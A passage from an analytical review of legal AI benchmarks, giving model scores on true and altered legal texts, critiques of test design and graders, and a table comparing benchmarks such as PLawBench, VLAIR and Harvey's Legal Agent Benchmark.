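| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

Giving models the true texts helped far more in law, by 21 to 36 points, than in medicine, by 1 to 3. Given the right documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash could nearly always tell which act applied, even when a later act had replaced an earlier one without mentioning it. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that current models lack the temporal logic to tell whether a provision is still in force.

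When given altered texts, every model but Llama scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing. Gemini's score fell from 70.5% to 14.0%, so it must have given up a correct answer on at least 56.5% of the questions. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the problem is more severe in law than in medicine, but this depends on which baseline is used. Every model but Llama lost more points in law when compared with its score on the true texts. Compared with their scores from memory, only the two GPT-OSS models lost more in law, and the other five lost more in medicine. Neither comparison is exact, because the researchers used different instructions to alter the legal and medical texts.

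The test is also harsh, because a lawyer with a forged copy of a regulation and no way to look up the original might be misled too. A model that does not know the answer has good reason to follow the text it gets, as a research tool normally should. The warning in the prompt allowed the models to doubt the sources but gave them no way to check them. In addition, a language model wrote the questions, and three other models, not lawyers, audited 100 of them.

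Checking an answer against a source is reliable only if the grader has the right version of the source. A judge model with the old text of the AI Act would probably approve an answer based on Article 43(3) and reject one based on the amended Article 2(2). Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend storing the version of each source that was in force on the date of the question. When the law changes, the old question can still test whether a model applies the law in force on a given date, and the benchmark's makers add a new question for the new law.

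### The cases side by side

PLawBench and Harvey's benchmark have separate rows in the table because they treat authorities differently:

| Case | Source of the tasks | What the scoring matches | Who grades | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWen, legal recommendations | Published audit cases | The wording of the whole answer against a reference | A program | Whether the answer names the right law |
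| Taiwan bar examination | Official examination questions | The chosen option, and at least one citation against the reference provision | A program | Valid alternative provisions and irrelevant extra citations |
| EU AI Act challenge | Questions that the benchmark's authors wrote, some from a model's drafts | Criteria for the text, and a list of articles | A judge model for the text, a program for the articles | Defensible articles outside the list, and changes in the law since 1 May 2026 |
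| US unemployment insurance | A government survey of state laws | Yes or no | A program | The cited law, and state laws that the survey omitted |
| Stanford study of research tools | Researchers' own questions, LegalBench and a bar course | The answer against the law, and the cited source against the answer | Trained human coders | How often the source was the only error, since one rate also includes wrong answers |
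| VLAIR | Questions from American law firms | The answer and its sources against a model answer | Lawyers and law librarians | How often the evaluators agreed, and the products that vendors withdrew |
| PLawBench | Court judgments, consultations and law firms' files | Expected facts, reasoning steps and provisions | A judge model | Wrong extra provisions in case analyses, and valid ones that the checklist lacks |
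| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Simulated client files | Every criterion on a checklist | Judge models | False statements that no criterion covers, and how many failures concern an authority |
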